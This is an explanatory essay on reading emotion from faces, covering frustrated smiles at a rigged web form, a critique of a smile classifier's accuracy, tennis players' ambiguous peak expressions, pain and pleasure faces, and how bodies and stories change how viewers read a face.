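People smile when they are frustrated as well as when they are in pain. Hoque, McDuff and Picard (2012), in *Exploring Temporal Patterns in Classifying Frustrated and Delighted Smiles*, studied how often people smile when a computer frustrates them. People who pretended to be frustrated rarely smiled, but nearly everyone smiled after struggling with a web form built to fail. The team then trained a program to tell frustrated smiles from delighted ones by how each smile developed over time.

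### Acted and elicited frustration

The acted displays came from 15 employees of a large corporation. Each sat in front of a webcam and spoke to a cartoon character named Sam, whose questions appeared on the screen. Sam asked them to describe one of their most frustrating experiences and then one of their most delightful, and encouraged them to show the emotion in their face and voice. Their answers to an earlier question, about why they had joined the study, were used as neutral clips. Each person provided three clips, for a total of 45.

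For the elicited displays, the researchers recruited 27 graduate students and told them they were testing the usability of a web form. The form rejected the first attempt because the date was not in the required format, which the form had not specified, and the second because the "About Me" answer was too short. A large timer ran in the middle of the screen, and a message falsely stated that 94.5 percent of earlier participants had finished within two minutes. The researchers disabled copying and pasting, so students had to retype their answers each time. After the third attempt, the students were shown a CAPTCHA, a distorted-text puzzle that websites use to block automated programs. It was almost impossible to read, and the form rejected whatever they typed.

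The computer then asked the students to look at the camera and explain why, unlike most people, they had failed to finish in time. Next it played a popular video of a baby laughing uncontrollably and asked them to tell a funny story from their past. Afterwards the students rated how frustrated and how delighted they had been. Three had guessed that the form was rigged, so the researchers discarded their frustration clips. Six told no funny story, two of them because they were still too frustrated. That left 24 frustrated, 21 delighted and 27 neutral clips.

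Close to 90 percent of the employees (13 or 14 of 15) did not smile while pretending to be frustrated, but close to 90 percent of the students (21 or 22 of 24) smiled while explaining their failure with the form. The students' own ratings confirmed that they had been frustrated.

The difference also showed up in automatic recognition. The researchers took 25 measurements of the face and 15 of the voice, averaged each over the whole clip, and trained five standard types of classifier to choose between frustration, delight and neutral. Average accuracy was 82 percent on the acted clips. On the elicited clips it was 42 percent, only slightly better than the 37.5 percent that answering "neutral" every time would have achieved.

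Besides the acting, the experiments differed in their participants and cameras, and the employees were recalling an old frustration while the students had just experienced one. It is also unclear how much someone had to smile to be counted. Some students began their explanation with a broad smile and then hardly smiled again in a clip of about half a minute. The 90 percent figure is therefore the share of people who smiled and doesn't measure how long they smiled.

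Hoque and colleagues suggest that the students smiled to be polite or to cope with a bad situation. The students were alone in the room, but they may still have been smiling out of politeness. The researchers cite an experiment by the psychologist Alan Fridlund in which people watched a pleasant video while believing their friends were watching it in another room. They smiled as much as people who watched it with their friends beside them. A student talking to a camera may likewise have an audience in mind.

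### How much evidence a smile provides

The two rates of smiling lead to very different likelihood ratios. Suppose that everyone who is delighted smiles and that delight and frustration are equally common. The probability that a smiling person is delighted is then the rate of smiling in delight divided by the sum of the two rates:

acted rate: 1 ÷ (1 + 0.1) = 0.91

elicited rate: 1 ÷ (1 + 0.9) = 0.53

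The likelihood ratio is 10 in the first case and 1.1 in the second. A developer who tested a smile detector on actors would conclude that smiles are strong evidence of delight, but with users like these students, a smile would be very weak evidence of it.

If one person in ten were delighted and the rest frustrated, the probability that a smiling person was delighted would be 53 percent at the smiling rate for acted frustration, but only 11 percent at the rate for elicited frustration.

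The assumption that all delighted people smile is probably too strong. For *More than just smiling* (Manokara, Teulings and colleagues, 2026), 163 Dutch speakers recounted occasions when they had felt each of 22 positive emotions. They sat alone with a camera and afterwards picked the few seconds in which they thought they had shown each emotion most strongly. Software detected AU12 in 89 percent of these clips for amusement and 83 percent for elation. If 89 percent replaces the assumed 100, the probability of delight after an elicited smile falls from 0.53 to 0.50, so the smile provides no evidence of delight. This check is rough because the two studies recorded people in different ways, but it suggests that 0.53 is more likely to be too high than too low.

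### Classifying smiles by their timing

Frustrated and delighted smiles may differ in how they develop over time, even if the presence of a smile may reveal little. In *Acted vs. natural frustration and delight*, the first report on these experiments, Hoque and Picard plotted smile strength in clips of eight students. In several clips, delighted smiles built gradually to a peak, while frustrated smiles were brief spikes. One student, representative of a few others, smiled in much the same way in both states.

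To test whether a program could use such patterns, Hoque and colleagues turned to a separate set of recordings, in which the students were silently filling out the form or watching the baby video. Many had moved out of the camera's view, which left 20 smiles from the form and 14 from the video. The program processed each smile in five steps:

1. It started the clip when the lips began to form a smile and ended it when they returned to neutral.
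2. Commercial face-analysis software gave every frame a smile intensity from 0 to 100, based on the mouth, the cheeks and the area around the eyes.
3. The program cut the clip into one-second segments of 30 frames.
4. It described each segment with four numbers: the percentage of frames above the whole clip's average intensity, the segment's own average, the change in intensity per frame, and the segment's peak divided by the clip's peak.
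5. A support vector machine used the resulting sequence of numbers to classify the smile as frustrated or delighted.

Suppose a smile's intensity averages 50 and peaks at 80. In one segment, the intensity climbs from 45 to 74, one point per frame. Of the 30 frames, 24 are above 50, so the four numbers are 80 percent, 59.5, 1 and 0.925. If the smile faded from 74 to 45 at the same rate, only the third number would change, to −1.

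A support vector machine needs inputs of equal length, but the smiles varied in length, so the researchers added zeros to the end of each sequence until it had 128 numbers, enough for 32 seconds. They then reduced the 128 numbers to four using principal component analysis, which finds the combinations of numbers that vary most across clips.

The classifier reached 92 percent accuracy. Ten people who watched the 34 clips without sound averaged 69 percent, recognising 84 percent of the delighted smiles and 54 percent of the frustrated ones. In one frustrated clip the smile was so strong that only one of the ten got it right. Still pictures were no easier. When 12 other people looked at eight photographs of smiling students, half of them frustrated, nobody identified more than four correctly.

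The viewers' 54 percent was close to guessing, since someone who flipped a coin would have recognised half of the frustrated smiles. Hoque and colleagues describe it as below chance because 59 percent of the clips were frustrated, but someone who answered "frustrated" every time would have recognised all the frustrated smiles. The viewers leaned towards "delighted", as one would expect of people who associate smiles with happiness.

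### Problems with the 92 percent

The test had only 34 clips. The reported accuracy of 92.3 percent doesn't match any whole number of clips, since 31 correct would be 91.2 percent and 32 would be 94.1. If 31 were classified correctly, the 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 77 to 97 percent.

The benefit of timing is even less certain. A simpler version of the classifier averaged the four numbers over the whole clip, which discarded the order of the segments, and still classified 29 clips correctly, or 85.3 percent. Keeping the order gained two or three clips. Two other models designed for sequences did worse than the simpler version, at 82.4 and 79.4 percent.

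Much of the simple version's success may have come from the intensity of the smiles, which averaged 76 in the delighted clips and 47 in the frustrated ones. If intensities followed a bell curve in each group, labeling every smile above 62 "delighted" and the rest "frustrated" would be right for roughly 73 percent of the clips without using timing.

Clip length is a more serious problem. The delighted smiles lasted 13.8 seconds on average and the frustrated ones 7.5. At four numbers per second, a typical delighted clip fills about 55 of the 128 places before the zeros begin, and a typical frustrated clip fills about 30. The classifier could learn to detect when the zeros start. Duration is a real property of a smile, but the difference here may come from the tasks. A funny video keeps prompting smiles, whereas someone filling out a form soon has to read the next field. Hoque and colleagues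 found that the overall rise or fall in intensity was the most useful feature, which suggests that the classifier used more than length. They did not test a classifier given only the duration, or cut all the clips to the same length.

The tasks also differed in that the students typed and searched for mistakes while filling in the frustrating form, which always came first, but sat and watched during the video. Because every frustrated smile came from the form and every delighted one from the video, the classifier may have learned to recognise the activity instead of the feeling.

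Hoque and colleagues tested the classifier by training it on 33 clips, trying it on the remaining one, and repeating this for every clip. The 34 clips came from only 27 students, so the training clips sometimes included the person in the test clip. The result therefore does not show how well the classifier would work on people who were not in its training clips. They warn that their method may give optimistic results and call for larger datasets.

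### Later experiments with frustrating machines

More recent studies have looked for smiles in people dealing with faulty machines, though those described here did not repeat the comparison between frustrated and delighted smiles. Stiber, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Signal or 'Noise'*, placed a coffee-making robot in a university hallway for about three weeks and recorded 49 people. Some of the robot's errors were planned, such as failing to put a cup under the machine, and others were accidental. People smiled in response to 60 percent of the 43 errors. They also smiled at other times in 62 percent of the 39 visits.

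These percentages are not directly comparable, because a first reaction to an error lasted about nine seconds and a visit lasted more than five minutes. People may well have smiled more per minute during errors. But an observer could not have told from a smile alone whether something had gone wrong, since people also smiled at their companions, passers-by and phones. Grimaces were rarer, following 21 percent of the errors, but more informative, because they never occurred at other times. In the terms introduced earlier, a grimace had low reliability as a sign of an error but high specificity. Stiber and colleagues have no ratings of frustration for these moments, so some people who smiled at the errors may have found them funny rather than frustrating.

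In *Beyond Overt Reactions*, Ngo, Jayaraman and colleagues (2026) put 30 people in a simulated self-driving car whose voice assistant malfunctioned. To cause frustration, the assistant repeatedly failed to place a food order, or kept switching to radio stations without music when the passenger asked for a particular artist. Participants rated these events as more frustrating than ones designed to cause surprise or confusion. AU12, the raising of the lip corners in a smile, was among the ten facial measurements that differed most consistently between the three states. Ngo and colleagues connect this with earlier findings that people smile when frustrated. However, they do not report which state had the most AU12, and the experiment included no events designed to cause delight.

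A larger study, *Why Robots Are Bad at Detecting Their Mistakes* (Janssens, De Bock and colleagues, 2025), corrected two weaknesses of the 2012 test. It used people's own judgments as labels, and it tested each model only on people the model had not been trained on. The researchers recorded 240 conversations between 40 people and a robot that explained recipes. The robot sometimes interrupted, made irrelevant comments, or gave too much or too little information. After each exchange, participants pressed a button to indicate whether the robot had made a mistake. The researchers trained several video models on about 2,600 exchanges, and the best had an AUROC of 0.48, slightly worse than guessing.

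The same method reached 0.78 on short online clips of people who looked clearly confused or neutral. The difference between this result and the one for real conversations resembles the gap between acted and elicited displays in the 2012 experiments. Seventeen human viewers did no better than the model on the real conversations. They judged 56 percent of the exchanges correctly, although answering "no mistake" every time would have scored 70 percent. Janssens and colleagues conclude that people often notice a robot's mistake without showing it. Their study was about perceived mistakes, which need not be frustrating, so it does not refute the smile classifier.

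Older experiments suggest that the rate of smiling depends on the situation. In *The Role of Frustration in Human–Robot Interaction*, Weidemann and Rußwinkel (2021) randomly assigned 30 people to work with robots that made errors in either nine or two of 11 ball handovers. The group that experienced nine errors reported more frustration, and more of its members smiled or laughed after an error. However, they also had more errors to react to, which alone would increase the number of people who smiled at least once. Eye-rolling, twisting the mouth and drawing the eyebrows together were among the movements that correlated with people's own frustration ratings. The researchers did not report such a correlation for smiling.

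In a 2018 driving-simulator study, *Recognizing Frustration of Drivers From Face Video Recordings and Brain Activation Measurements*, the more frustrated drivers rated themselves, the more likely they were to raise their chins and press and pucker their lips. This expression did not include a smile. The students had been explaining themselves to a camera, and the people in the 2021 experiment were working with a robot that seemed to respond to them. A driver stuck behind a slow car may have less reason to smile. If so, the 90 percent rate applies to frustration in conversation-like situations and would be too high for frustration in general.

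McDuff also worked with Abdić, Fridman and others on *Driver Frustration Detection from Audio and Video in the Wild*, a study of 20 drivers using a voice-controlled navigation system. Their program recognised frustration with 81.2 percent accuracy from a single video clip, and 88.5 percent after combining nine video and audio clips. Unlike the smile classifier, it was tested only on drivers absent from its training data. The figures are uncertain with so few drivers, but they suggest that the face and voice can provide useful evidence when the situation is fixed. Every clip came from the same kind of exchange with the same kind of device, so the program did not have to work out what the driver was doing.

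Fridman's blog post about the study, *Detecting Driver Frustration from Audio and Video in the Wild*, shows two of the drivers. The one most viewers would expect to be frustrated rated their frustration 1 out of 10, and the other rated theirs 9.

### Kinds of smile and the limits of timing

Researchers have long tried to sort smiles by appearance. The best-known distinction is between an enjoyment or "Duchenne" smile, which combines AU12 with the raised cheeks of AU6, and a polite smile, which has AU12 alone. *A Psychological Guide to Upper Face Botulinum Toxin Injections* (2025) notes that smiles without AU6 can look polite but less genuine to viewers. However, AU6 is a poor guide to what the person smiling feels. Hoque and colleagues cite a 1991 study in which preschool children showed more Duchenne smiles after failing at a task than after succeeding.

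Other researchers classify smiles by their social purpose. *Shades of smiles*, published in 2026, distinguishes reward smiles, which communicate a positive experience, from affiliative smiles, which maintain social bonds, and dominance smiles, which assert status. All three contain AU12. In this scheme, raised cheeks (AU6) are part of the dominance smile, along with the wrinkled nose and raised upper lip that also appear in grimaces of pain. Raised cheeks therefore have a different meaning in each of the two classifications.

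Timing offers another way to sort smiles. A smile has an onset, when its intensity rises, an apex, and an offset, when its intensity falls. According to *Spontaneous vs. Posed smiles* (2016), spontaneous smiles are weaker than posed ones, last longer, and appear and fade more slowly. Researchers are still developing systems to recognise genuine smiles, such as *HadaSmileNet* (2025). But a frustrated smile can be spontaneous, so correctly ruling out a posed smile does not establish that the person is happy.

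Duration does not separate the types neatly either. *Learning to Generate Context-Sensitive Backchannel Smiles for Embodied AI Agents* (2024) measured the smiles people give while listening to someone speak, which were mostly faint and lasted 3.2 seconds on average. The frustrated smiles in the 2012 experiment lasted more than twice as long, so a program that treated only brief smiles as polite would have misclassified many of them.

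Ambadar and colleagues found that different kinds of smile differ in timing. The title of their study, which *Salience Adjustment for Context-Based Emotion Recognition* (2025) cites, refers to smiles "perceived as" amused, polite or embarrassed, so the labels came from observers. Timing can therefore help a program predict how a smile will look to other people, and it may provide some evidence about what the person feels, but it cannot identify what the person is smiling about.

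Events before a smile can help with interpreting it. Someone who scowled a moment earlier may be smiling to hide annoyance, although *Gaze allocation and evaluations of dynamic smiles following angry versus neutral expressions*, a 2026 study, notes that there is still little evidence on how a preceding expression affects the way people judge a smile. In the 2012 experiment, the most useful information was on the student's screen. Hoque and colleagues labelled each smile according to what the screen showed, so a program that read the browser's log could have matched all 34 labels without any video, though it would have been wrong about any student who found the broken form funny.

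## Tennis players' faces at the moment of winning or losing

People can look pleased when they are frustrated or distressed when they are triumphant. In *Context Reconsidered*, Barrett (2022) shows a close-up of a woman with furrowed brows, eyes pinched tight and a gaping mouth, and describes her as screaming in terror. The uncropped photograph shows Serena Williams, triumphant after beating her sister Venus at the 2008 US Open. The same facial movements appear in a pain grimace, so a pain detector might well give this face a high score.

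One photograph proves little, because an author can choose the most misleading one available. A more systematic test had appeared in 2012.

### Faces, bodies and both together

In *Body Cues, Not Facial Expressions, Discriminate Between Intense Positive and Negative Emotions*, Aviezer, Trope and Todorov (2012) asked whether people can tell positive from negative emotions at their peak. For their tennis pictures, they searched Google for players "reacting to winning a point" or "reacting to losing a point" and collected 176 photographs of professionals, 88 for each outcome.

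Princeton University's *Don't read my lips!* (2013), an account of the research, describes three groups of 15 viewers. One group saw only faces, another only bodies, and the third both together. Viewers rated valence from 1 (most negative) to 9 (most positive), with 5 as neutral. Those who saw bodies, with or without faces, told winners from losers, but those who saw only faces rated both as equally negative.

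The experiment used the outcome of the point as its standard, since nobody asked the players how they felt. The outcome is a reasonable substitute for self-reports of valence. According to *Examining the relation between emotional experiences and emotional expressions*, players in sports like tennis report almost only positive emotions after winning a point. The outcome would be a poorer guide to specific emotions, such as relief or pride.

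The result was a problem for both sides of the debate about facial displays. In a follow-up study, *Thrill of Victory or Agony of Defeat?*, Aviezer, Messinger and colleagues (2015) point out that the basic-emotion view and its rivals had agreed that a face clearly shows whether a feeling is good or bad, and that intense displays are easier to read than faint ones. Todorov compared the peak of emotion to a loudspeaker turned up so far that the sound distorts.

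In a second experiment, the researchers pasted faces onto bodies from the opposite situation, such as a winner's face on a loser's body. Viewers' judgments mostly followed the body.

A third experiment used faces from situations outside sport. Medical Xpress' *Body language, not facial expressions, broadcasts what's happening to us* (2012) lists some of them, including seeing one's home after a lavish makeover, having an orgasm, attending a funeral and undergoing a body piercing. Viewers who saw the faces alone rated those from positive situations as more negative than those from negative situations. When the researchers put the faces on bodies in victory, defeat or pain, the ratings again tended to follow the body, so a face from a moment of triumph could pass for a face in pain on the body of someone getting a piercing.

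The fourth experiment tested whether the body changed how people saw the face or only the label they chose for it. Participants imitated winning and losing faces shown on matching or opposite bodies, and a separate group judged the imitations. The imitations shifted towards the emotion of the body, so the body had affected how people saw the face.

### Emotion that viewers wrongly saw in the face

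Most viewers did not realise how much they relied on the body. Eight of the 15 who saw whole players (53 percent) said they had relied on the face. The researchers also described the task to another group without showing any pictures. Of these people, 80 percent expected to judge by the face alone, 20 percent by the face and body together, and none by the body alone.

Aviezer, Trope and Todorov call the emotion that viewers saw in these faces "illusory". Someone who looks at a whole player judges triumph or defeat from the clenched fist or slumped shoulders, and then sees that emotion in the face. The face seems to confirm the judgment, although people who see it alone cannot tell which emotion the player feels.

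This illusion can affect the training data for recognition systems. If annotators label a whole photograph and a developer then crops it to the face, the label may depend on a fist that is no longer in the image. Telling annotators to judge only the face may not solve the problem, because many will believe they are already doing so.

A later experiment shows both the strength and the limits of the body's influence. Wang, Xia and Zhang (2017), in *Face-body integration of intense emotional expressions of victory and defeat*, collected 60 pictures of tennis, table tennis and badminton players, and made another 60 by swapping faces between winners and losers. Fifteen students rated the valence of each face on the same 1-to-9 scale.

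| | On a winner's body | On a loser's body |
|---|---|---|
| Winner's face | 6.82 | 5.51 |
| Loser's face | 5.32 | 3.78 |

Students rated the same face about 1.4 points higher on average when it was on a winner's body than on a loser's, even though they were rating the face. They rated winners' faces about 1.6 points higher than losers' faces on the same kind of body. The faces mattered about as much as the bodies, which does not fit the idea that such faces are uninformative. The camera angle may be one reason, since nine in ten of these pictures were front views, whereas 78 percent of the faces in the original tennis set were turned to one side.

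A faster test gave similar results. Twenty-one students saw each player for a fifth of a second and judged whether the face was positive or negative. They were right 75.7 percent of the time when the face and body matched and 52.5 percent when they didn't. If the students had ignored the faces and followed the bodies, they would have judged only 24 percent of the mismatched pictures correctly. Their score of near 50 percent suggests that the face and the body influenced their answers about equally.

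The body also changed which emotion people named. Another 19 students called a winner's face happy 63 percent of the time when it was shown on its own body, but 30 percent of the time on a loser's body. They called a loser's face happy 15 percent of the time on its own body and 38 percent of the time on a winner's.

### Which results held up

FORRT's *Body Cues, Not Facial Expressions, Discriminate Between Intense Positive and Negative Emotions*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists two attempts to repeat the 2012 work. One was part of a 2018 project in which Camerer and colleagues repeated 21 social science experiments from *Nature* and *Science*. They found a clear difference between the average ratings of winning and losing bodies (p ≈ 0.0001), and the atlas records the replication as successful. The reported comparison confirms that bodies are informative, but it does not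 test the more surprising claim that faces are not.

The other attempt, *I react to bodies but not faces* (Pillaud, Chassaing-Monjou and Cottin, 2026), consisted of five experiments that repeated the original comparison of faces, bodies and whole people and extended it to other tasks. The atlas lists the outcome as mixed. The original effect on valence ratings appeared again, but the results as a whole only partly confirmed what the researchers had set out to show. The weaker support therefore seems to have come from the added tasks, not the ratings.

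Several other studies have also found that viewers are poor at judging isolated peak faces. For *Can Perceivers Differentiate Intense Facial Expressions?*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) ran the same kind of search for tennis pictures and chose 50 intense faces. Forty-five students rated the faces from 1 to 7, giving the winners an average of 3.06 and the losers 2.94, a difference that chance could easily explain. Both averages were below the midpoint of 4, so the winners again looked unhappy.

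In *Perception of emotion in the facial expressions and body language of athletes*, people rated the faces of losing tennis players as more positive than those of winners, and became more accurate when they could also see the body. If viewers reliably give losers the higher rating, they are not just guessing, because reversing their ratings would identify winners more often than chance.

*Motion Increases Recognition of Naturalistic Postures but not Facial Expressions* (2021) compared still and moving images from professional matches. Motion helped people judge bodies but not faces, so the limits of still photographs do not fully explain why the faces are hard to read. Viewers did best when they saw the whole person, but they were poor at the task overall, and their judgments of winners' isolated faces were worse than chance. A tendency to answer "lost" whenever a face looked strained would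 be enough to explain the below-chance result.

There is less evidence for the findings from composites, which put faces on swapped bodies, and even less for those on mimicry. The comparison from the 2018 project used neither, and Pillaud and colleagues based their work on the first of the four original experiments. Wang, Xia and Zhang found that swapping bodies changes how people see a face, but not that the body overrides the face.

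### Information that viewers do not use

When people cannot tell two sets of faces apart, the faces may be alike or may differ in ways people don't use. To find out which was true of the tennis players, Aviezer and colleagues returned to the 176 photographs in 2015. An expert FACS coder, who saw only the cropped faces and did not know the outcomes, checked each face for four action units, and a second expert checked part of the set. The last column below gives the likelihood ratio for winning over losing, calculated from the study's percentages.

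| Action unit | Winners | Losers | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AU12 (smile) | 27.3% | 10.2% | 2.7 |
| AU27 (mouth stretched open) | 53.4% | 31.8% | 1.7 |
| AU6 (cheeks raised) | 52.3% | 39.8% | 1.3 |
| AU4 (brow lowered) | 45.5% | 36.4% | 1.3 |

The differences for the smile and the open mouth were statistically significant, and the other two were not, so the faces did hold some information about the outcome. Smiling had low reliability as a sign of winning, since nearly three-quarters of the winners did not smile, but its specificity was about 90 percent. Lowered brows, which people associate with anger, were if anything more common among winners.

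A formula that used only AU12 and AU27 classified 65.3 percent of the photographs correctly, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. The researchers do not describe a test on new photographs, which would probably give a slightly lower figure. But they coded only four of more than 40 action units, because many of the faces were partly hidden or turned away, and coding more might separate winners from losers better.

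*Compositionality in the language of emotion* also suggests that winners' faces are more active. It draws on 350 pictures of athletes that Cavicchio and Sandler had coded for face and body. Winners typically showed a more complex set of facial movements than losers.

Viewers can see this extra activity. In the 2012 research, people had also rated the intensity of muscular activity in each face, regardless of whether the expression was positive or negative. Those ratings were higher for winners and predicted the outcome correctly 63.1 percent of the time, almost as well as the two action units. Yet people did not use this difference in intensity when they rated how positive or negative the same faces were. All four action units, including the smile, were associated with ratings further from neutral, whether positive or negative. Viewers seem to have treated movement as a sign of how strong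 the emotion was, without knowing whether it was good or bad.

Aviezer and colleagues tested whether a hint would help viewers tell winners from losers by their faces. They divided 75 new participants into three groups of 25. They told one group that more expressive faces were more likely to be reactions to positive situations, told another the opposite, and gave the third no hint. All three groups rated winners and losers alike, on the negative side of neutral. The two groups with opposite hints gave each photograph almost the same average rating, with correlations of 0.95 for winners and 0.93 for losers. Viewers agreed closely about how a face looked, but their ratings were unrelated to whether the player had won.

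However, the experiment may understate people's ability to tell winners from losers, because participants rated the valence of each face and did not have to guess the outcome. Someone could accept that expressive faces often belong to winners and still think a particular face looks miserable. The researchers also avoided mentioning the smile or the open mouth so that participants would not search for single features.

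In a more direct test, Huang and colleagues showed 36 students a winner's face and a loser's face side by side and asked them to pick out the winner or, in other rounds, the loser. The students were right about 63 percent of the time, clearly better than chance. On the scale used for smile detectors, that is an A′ of about 63.

Huang and colleagues made the task harder in one respect by using only intense faces that showed at least three of the four action units from the 2015 study. This removed much of the difference in facial activity between winners and losers, but the students still did better than chance.

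But the pairing also helped the students. They knew that exactly one of the two players had won, and they could compare the two faces, which a person who sees only one strained face can't do. This clearly fits Barrett's argument that the choices an experimenter offers are a form of context.

Eye tracking showed that the students looked more at the mouths of winners and the eyes of losers, but they looked at the faces in much the same way whether they chose correctly or not.

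### Expected and real faces in pain and pleasure

Studies have also reported very similar faces in people in pain and people experiencing sexual pleasure. In *Distinct facial expressions represent pain and pleasure across cultures*, Chen, Crivelli and colleagues (2018) asked what people expect these faces to look like.

The researchers recruited 40 white European and 40 Chinese observers. Each watched 3,600 short animations of a face making a random combination of one to four movements, out of 42 available action units, and labelled each animation "pain", "orgasm" or "other". Most combinations looked like neither pain nor orgasm, but over thousands of trials the researchers could work out which movements led a given observer to choose each label. They used this to model each observer's mental image of the two faces.

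The images of pain and orgasm had no typical facial movement in common. In both groups' images of pain, the face drew inwards, with a lowered brow (AU4), raised cheeks (AU6), a wrinkled nose (AU9), a raised upper lip (AU10) and stretched lips (AU20). Both groups' images of orgasm had raised brows, with a wide-open mouth among the Europeans and a smile among the Chinese observers. A statistical classifier distinguished the pain models from the orgasm models, giving the correct answer an average probability of at least 0.96, and 104 new observers could also identify most of the models.

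Chen and colleagues take this as a reason to doubt that peak faces are uninformative. But their models describe the faces people have in mind, so they also compared the models with 11 studies of faces people made in pain and three of faces made during orgasm. The real pain and orgasm faces overlapped much more than the modelled ones. Most studies of both states reported a lowered brow, raised cheeks, a raised upper lip, closed eyes and an open mouth. Only pain was usually accompanied by tightened lids (AU7), a raised chin (AU17) and blinking (AU45).

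The findings are therefore compatible with the 2012 experiments. People have clear and different ideas of the faces of pain and pleasure, while the actual faces share many movements and differ in a few. An actor who poses "pain" probably draws on such a mental image, and other people will recognise the pose because they share that image. A program trained on posed faces would then learn a sharp boundary that real faces often cross. The comparison for pleasure is less certain than the one for pain because it rests on only three studies, all with Western participants.

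### What a machine could learn from these faces

How well a recognition system could do depends on whether the information is missing from the face or present but unused. If winners and losers made every facial display equally often, no program could do better than chance from the face alone, however large its network or training set. The developer would have to give it the body, the score or the sound of the crowd as additional input.

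If players' faces contain information about who won that people do not use, a program might do better than people. Programs have already outperformed observers in this way at telling real pain from faked pain. The program would have to be trained on match results, from which it could learn that an open mouth or a smile suggests a win. Training it on viewers' labels would teach it to call both winners and losers negative.

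The evidence suggests that the tennis players' faces contain some unused information about who won, but not much. By the 2015 percentages, 33 of the 176 players smiled, and 24 of those 33 had won. Seeing a smile would therefore raise the probability of a win from 50 to 73 percent, while seeing no smile would lower it only to 45 percent. Human experts coded these faces, and software would add its own errors, especially on faces turned to the side.

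Aviezer and colleagues suggested in 2015 trying machine learning on winning and losing faces. The closest test so far, *Recognizing affective states from the expressive behavior of tennis players* (Jekauc, Burkart and colleagues, 2024), used players' bodies. The researchers filmed 15 amateurs in official matches and selected 311 scenes after won points and 311 after lost ones, excluding any in which the path of the ball revealed the result. Their neural networks received about three seconds of video or the positions of the player's joints.

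The labels came from the score rather than from annotators, so the networks could learn cues that viewers overlook. The best network still classified only 68.9 percent of scenes correctly, which matched or exceeded human observers in many comparisons. Both people and networks recognised lost points better than won ones.

That figure is not directly comparable with the 65.3 percent for two facial movements, because one comes from photographs of professionals at dramatic moments and the other from amateurs between ordinary rallies. Both were measured against a standard that does not depend on how a player looks to other people.

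### From match points to ordinary moments

The tennis photographs are an extreme sample. A search for players "reacting" to a point tends to return striking pictures, and a photographer may take hundreds of frames to get one. Most points produce much weaker reactions. Jekauc and colleagues cite research in which players were more expressive at crucial stages of a match. The amateurs in their own study also seem to have had body language that was harder to read than that of the players in the 2012 photographs.

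Huang and colleagues compared peak faces with milder ones from within a second of the peak. Students rated the milder winning faces at 4.54 and the losing ones at 2.08 on the scale from 1 to 7, and chose correctly between pairs 83 percent of the time. This suggests that confusion about valence is worst at the peak and may clear within a second. However, the researchers had picked milder faces that showed movements typical of positive or negative emotion. The 83 percent accuracy shows that people can read a smile or a scowl that fits the outcome, but it doesn't measure how often players show one.

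Athletes' expressions may differ in other situations. Aviezer and colleagues suggest that tennis has its own norms for how openly players may celebrate or despair. *Female athletes explicitly gesture in emotional situations* describes studies of Olympic and Paralympic judo in which blind and sighted athletes showed specific patterns of face and body movement after winning or losing whole fights. The athletes changed these displays at the medal ceremony, when they had time to control them.

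Milder faces are often easier to read than those in the tennis experiments, so the experiments do not show that viewers can never tell a pleased face from an unhappy one. Milder faces can still mislead, as with the students who smiled at a broken web form. Huang and colleagues suggest that accuracy rises with an expression's intensity, then falls at the extreme. If so, a system that assigns higher confidence to stronger facial movements will give its highest confidence scores to some of the faces that are hardest to interpret.

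## The same face on different bodies, and people whose faces are hidden

Tennis players' faces at the peak of emotion are hard to read alone, so viewers had good reason to rely on the body. A harder test of context uses faces that most people label the same way in isolation. Psychologists have put such a face in different surroundings to see whether viewers read it differently. Others have hidden the face to see what viewers can work out without it.

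### A disgusted face on an angry body

In *Angry, Disgusted, or Afraid?* (2008), Aviezer, Hassin and colleagues pasted posed photographs of disgusted faces onto bodies that conveyed disgust, fear, sadness or anger. The angry bodies, for example, had clenched fists. Viewers chose the word that best described the emotion in the face.

Viewers saw identical disgusted faces on bodies that conveyed four different emotions. They called the faces disgusted 91 percent of the time on disgusted bodies, 59 percent on fearful ones, 35 percent on sad ones and 11 percent on angry ones. They labelled 87 percent of the faces on angry bodies "anger".

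The effect was larger when the posed face looked more like the usual expression of the body's emotion. Posed disgust and anger both lower the brows and narrow the eyes, whereas posed fear raises the brows and widens the eyes. Viewers therefore almost always saw anger when the disgusted face was on an angry body, but most still saw disgust when it was on a fearful body. They seem to have used the body to choose among the emotions that the face could plausibly express, and fear was not an easy fit for this face.

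The researchers also tracked viewers' eyes. People normally look more at the eyes than the mouth of an angry face, and divide their attention more evenly when a face shows disgust. When a disgusted face appeared on an angry body, viewers looked more at the eyes, as they would with an angry face, and they divided their attention more evenly when an angry face appeared on a disgusted body. These changes appeared the first time viewers looked at the face, which counts against the idea that they first read the face normally and then corrected their answer to fit the body.

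The result does not settle the dispute between the two views of emotion. The resistance to fear suggests that the face limits what answers people give, as the basic-emotion view predicts. But a fall from 91 to 11 percent is far too large to be just an adjustment to a fixed meaning, which fits Barrett's view better.

### Faces paired with stories

Words alone can also change how people interpret a face. Carroll and Russell (1996), in *Do Facial Expressions Signal Specific Emotions?*, told people a short story about someone and then showed them a photograph of that person's face. In one story, a woman books a table at an exclusive restaurant months ahead. She waits far longer than promised while the staff seat people who arrived after her. The photograph showed a standard posed expression of fear, but most people said the woman was angry.

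Carroll and Russell predicted that the story would determine which emotion people saw in a face, as long as the two matched in valence (how pleasant the feeling is) and arousal (how agitated the person is). Fear and anger are both unpleasant and agitated, so a fearful face is compatible with a story about an insult. The prediction held in all 22 combinations they tested. The story was especially influential when it suggested a state outside the usual list of basic emotions. For example, people judged someone with a "fearful" face in a painful situation to be in pain.

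The researchers chose pairs of faces and stories that met their condition, so the 22 out of 22 result doesn't show how often stories override faces in general. They did not claim that a broad smile in the restaurant would look angry.

Even judgments of isolated faces depend partly on the answers viewers are offered. According to Barrett, 95 percent of the studies in a major meta-analysis of emotion recognition offered a small set of options, and Western participants gave the expected answer about 85 percent of the time. When people can answer more freely, they may say a scowling person is sad, hungry or trying to avoid company.

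### The Kuleshov effect

Film editors have long believed that they can change the meaning of a face by cutting to another shot. In a famous demonstration, the Soviet director Lev Kuleshov reportedly combined one expressionless close-up of the actor Ivan Mosjoukine with several scenes. Audiences are said to have seen hunger in his face when the next shot showed a bowl of soup, and grief when it showed a coffin. The films no longer exist, and accounts of them differ. Szaszkó and Loebus (2026), in *Context shapes evaluation of emotional valence, not emotional categorization*, describe shots of a dead woman and a girl at play. *Cryptic Emotions and the Emergence of a Metatheory of Mind* describes shots of a dead child and an attractive woman on a couch, and questions whether completely neutral faces produce the effect that Kuleshov's student Vsevolod Pudovkin reported.

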